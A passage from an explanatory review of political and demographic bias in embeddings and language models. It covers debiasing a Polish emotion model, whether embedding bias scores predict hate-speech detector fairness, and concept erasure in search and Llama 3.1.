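Even unrelated variables would explain about 24% of the variation in the scores on average, because the regressions used five variables for only 22 politicians. After the deletion, the figures for sentences are no higher than that. The figure for names is still well above 24%, but with so few politicians the evidence is weak (p = 0.076). The gender effect is even less certain, because only two of the politicians were women.

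Plisiecki and colleagues use the deletion to diagnose bias and don't recommend it as a fix. Some mentions of politicians are hard to catch. The most frequently named politician, Jarosław Kaczyński, had a twin brother in the same party, and tweets about the brother remained in the data. The underlying language model may also have had associations before it was trained on emotions.

Erasing party from the vectors beforehand would probably have helped only partly. A single penalty for a whole party would have been harder to learn, but the model could still have learned a separate penalty for each politician, because their names would still have had different vectors.

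Withholding the words removed more of the slant but made the model considerably less accurate. The new model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.88 for the original. Averaging word scores from an emotional dictionary gave only 0.57.

The model without words also gave noisier scores to bare names, so the test could have missed a party gap as large as the original one. The results for sentences are better evidence, because the estimates are more precise and the gaps between the two main parties were close to zero. Plisiecki also tested whether the two models' scores differed in the way the original slant would predict. The coefficient was 0.78 (standard error 0.19), where 1 would mean that the new model had none of the old slant and 0 that it had all of it. The new model may therefore have kept about a fifth of the slant, or none.

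### Whether embedding scores predict what a classifier does

If slant can enter at so many points, a low bias score for the embedding may not predict low bias in the finished system. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this for gender and race in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*. They applied hard and soft debiasing to word2vec, FastText and GloVe vectors, then trained hate-speech detectors on every version.

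They distinguished two ways a detector can be unfair. Author bias means it flags harmless posts by one group more often, and target bias means it misses more of the hate directed at one group. A detector could flag harmless posts by conservatives too often and also miss abuse aimed at them, and fixing one problem wouldn't necessarily fix the other.

Soft debiasing of the word2vec vectors for gender had conflicting effects on the embedding scores, before any detector was used. It improved the average distance between gendered words and supposedly neutral ones from 0.813 to 0.896 (1 is ideal), but worsened the strength of stereotyped analogies from 0.147 to 0.212 (0 is ideal).

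Sun and colleagues found that the scores predicted target bias but not author bias. Detectors that used embeddings with better stereotype scores tended to miss fewer attacks on Asian and Black people, relative to attacks on white people. Those that used embeddings with better sentiment scores tended to miss fewer attacks on women, relative to attacks on men. However, on two of the three scores, detectors with fairer embeddings also tended to label fewer posts as hateful, and so missed more hate overall.

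The prediction may be less reliable than it looks. For either gender or race, the scores come from only nine tables of vectors (three embeddings in three versions each). Most direct comparisons before and after debiasing were not significant. In one of the few clear changes, the detector became worse at catching hate against women relative to men when it used debiased word2vec vectors.

Sun and colleagues also list posts that debiased models caught and the originals missed, such as "Well that's ok-you're a girl." They chose these from the posts that had moved furthest towards the hateful label, so the list can't show how common such successes were. Testing a political detector directly on posts by and about each side would be safer than relying on an axis score or WEAT.

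### Search engines and language models

Erasure is harder in search than in matching whole documents. Fan and colleagues mention earlier work in which LEACE gave mixed results for multilingual search, and suggest that it may work less well when a system compares short queries with long documents. Political search also makes this kind of comparison, and Tang and colleagues found that current search models still slightly favour articles from the query's political side.

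If left-leaning and right-leaning articles have the same average vector, no query can favour one side on average across the whole collection. The results a user sees can still favour one side, because they are perhaps ten articles out of thousands, nearly all about the subject of the query. Among articles on inheritance tax, the right-leaning ones could still be closer to "death tax" on average. Even if they weren't, the ten highest scores could come mainly from one side.

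In a language model, many more layers process the vectors after the erasure. Because these layers aren't linear, they might have recovered information about party even if Tam had used LEACE on Llama 3.1 instead of subtracting a single direction. In Kiepura and colleagues' experiments, a network with only two hidden layers could recover most of the language information.

Erasure may work better against a model's later layers than against a probe. A probe is trained specifically to find what is left, whereas the later layers learned from the original activations and may not respond to the remaining traces. Counting slanted completions before and after the erasure would show whether this is true of a given model. Including prompts unrelated to politics would help show whether the erasure damages other completions.

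Some systems are designed to provide the information that erasure removes. PRISM's document embeddings have a separate dimension for an article's position on each controversial topic, and readers who want to compare outlets need those dimensions. Because the dimensions are named, it is also easy to leave one out, for example to compare articles without regard to their position on guns. A classifier could still guess the omitted position, though, if an article's positions on other topics are enough to predict it.
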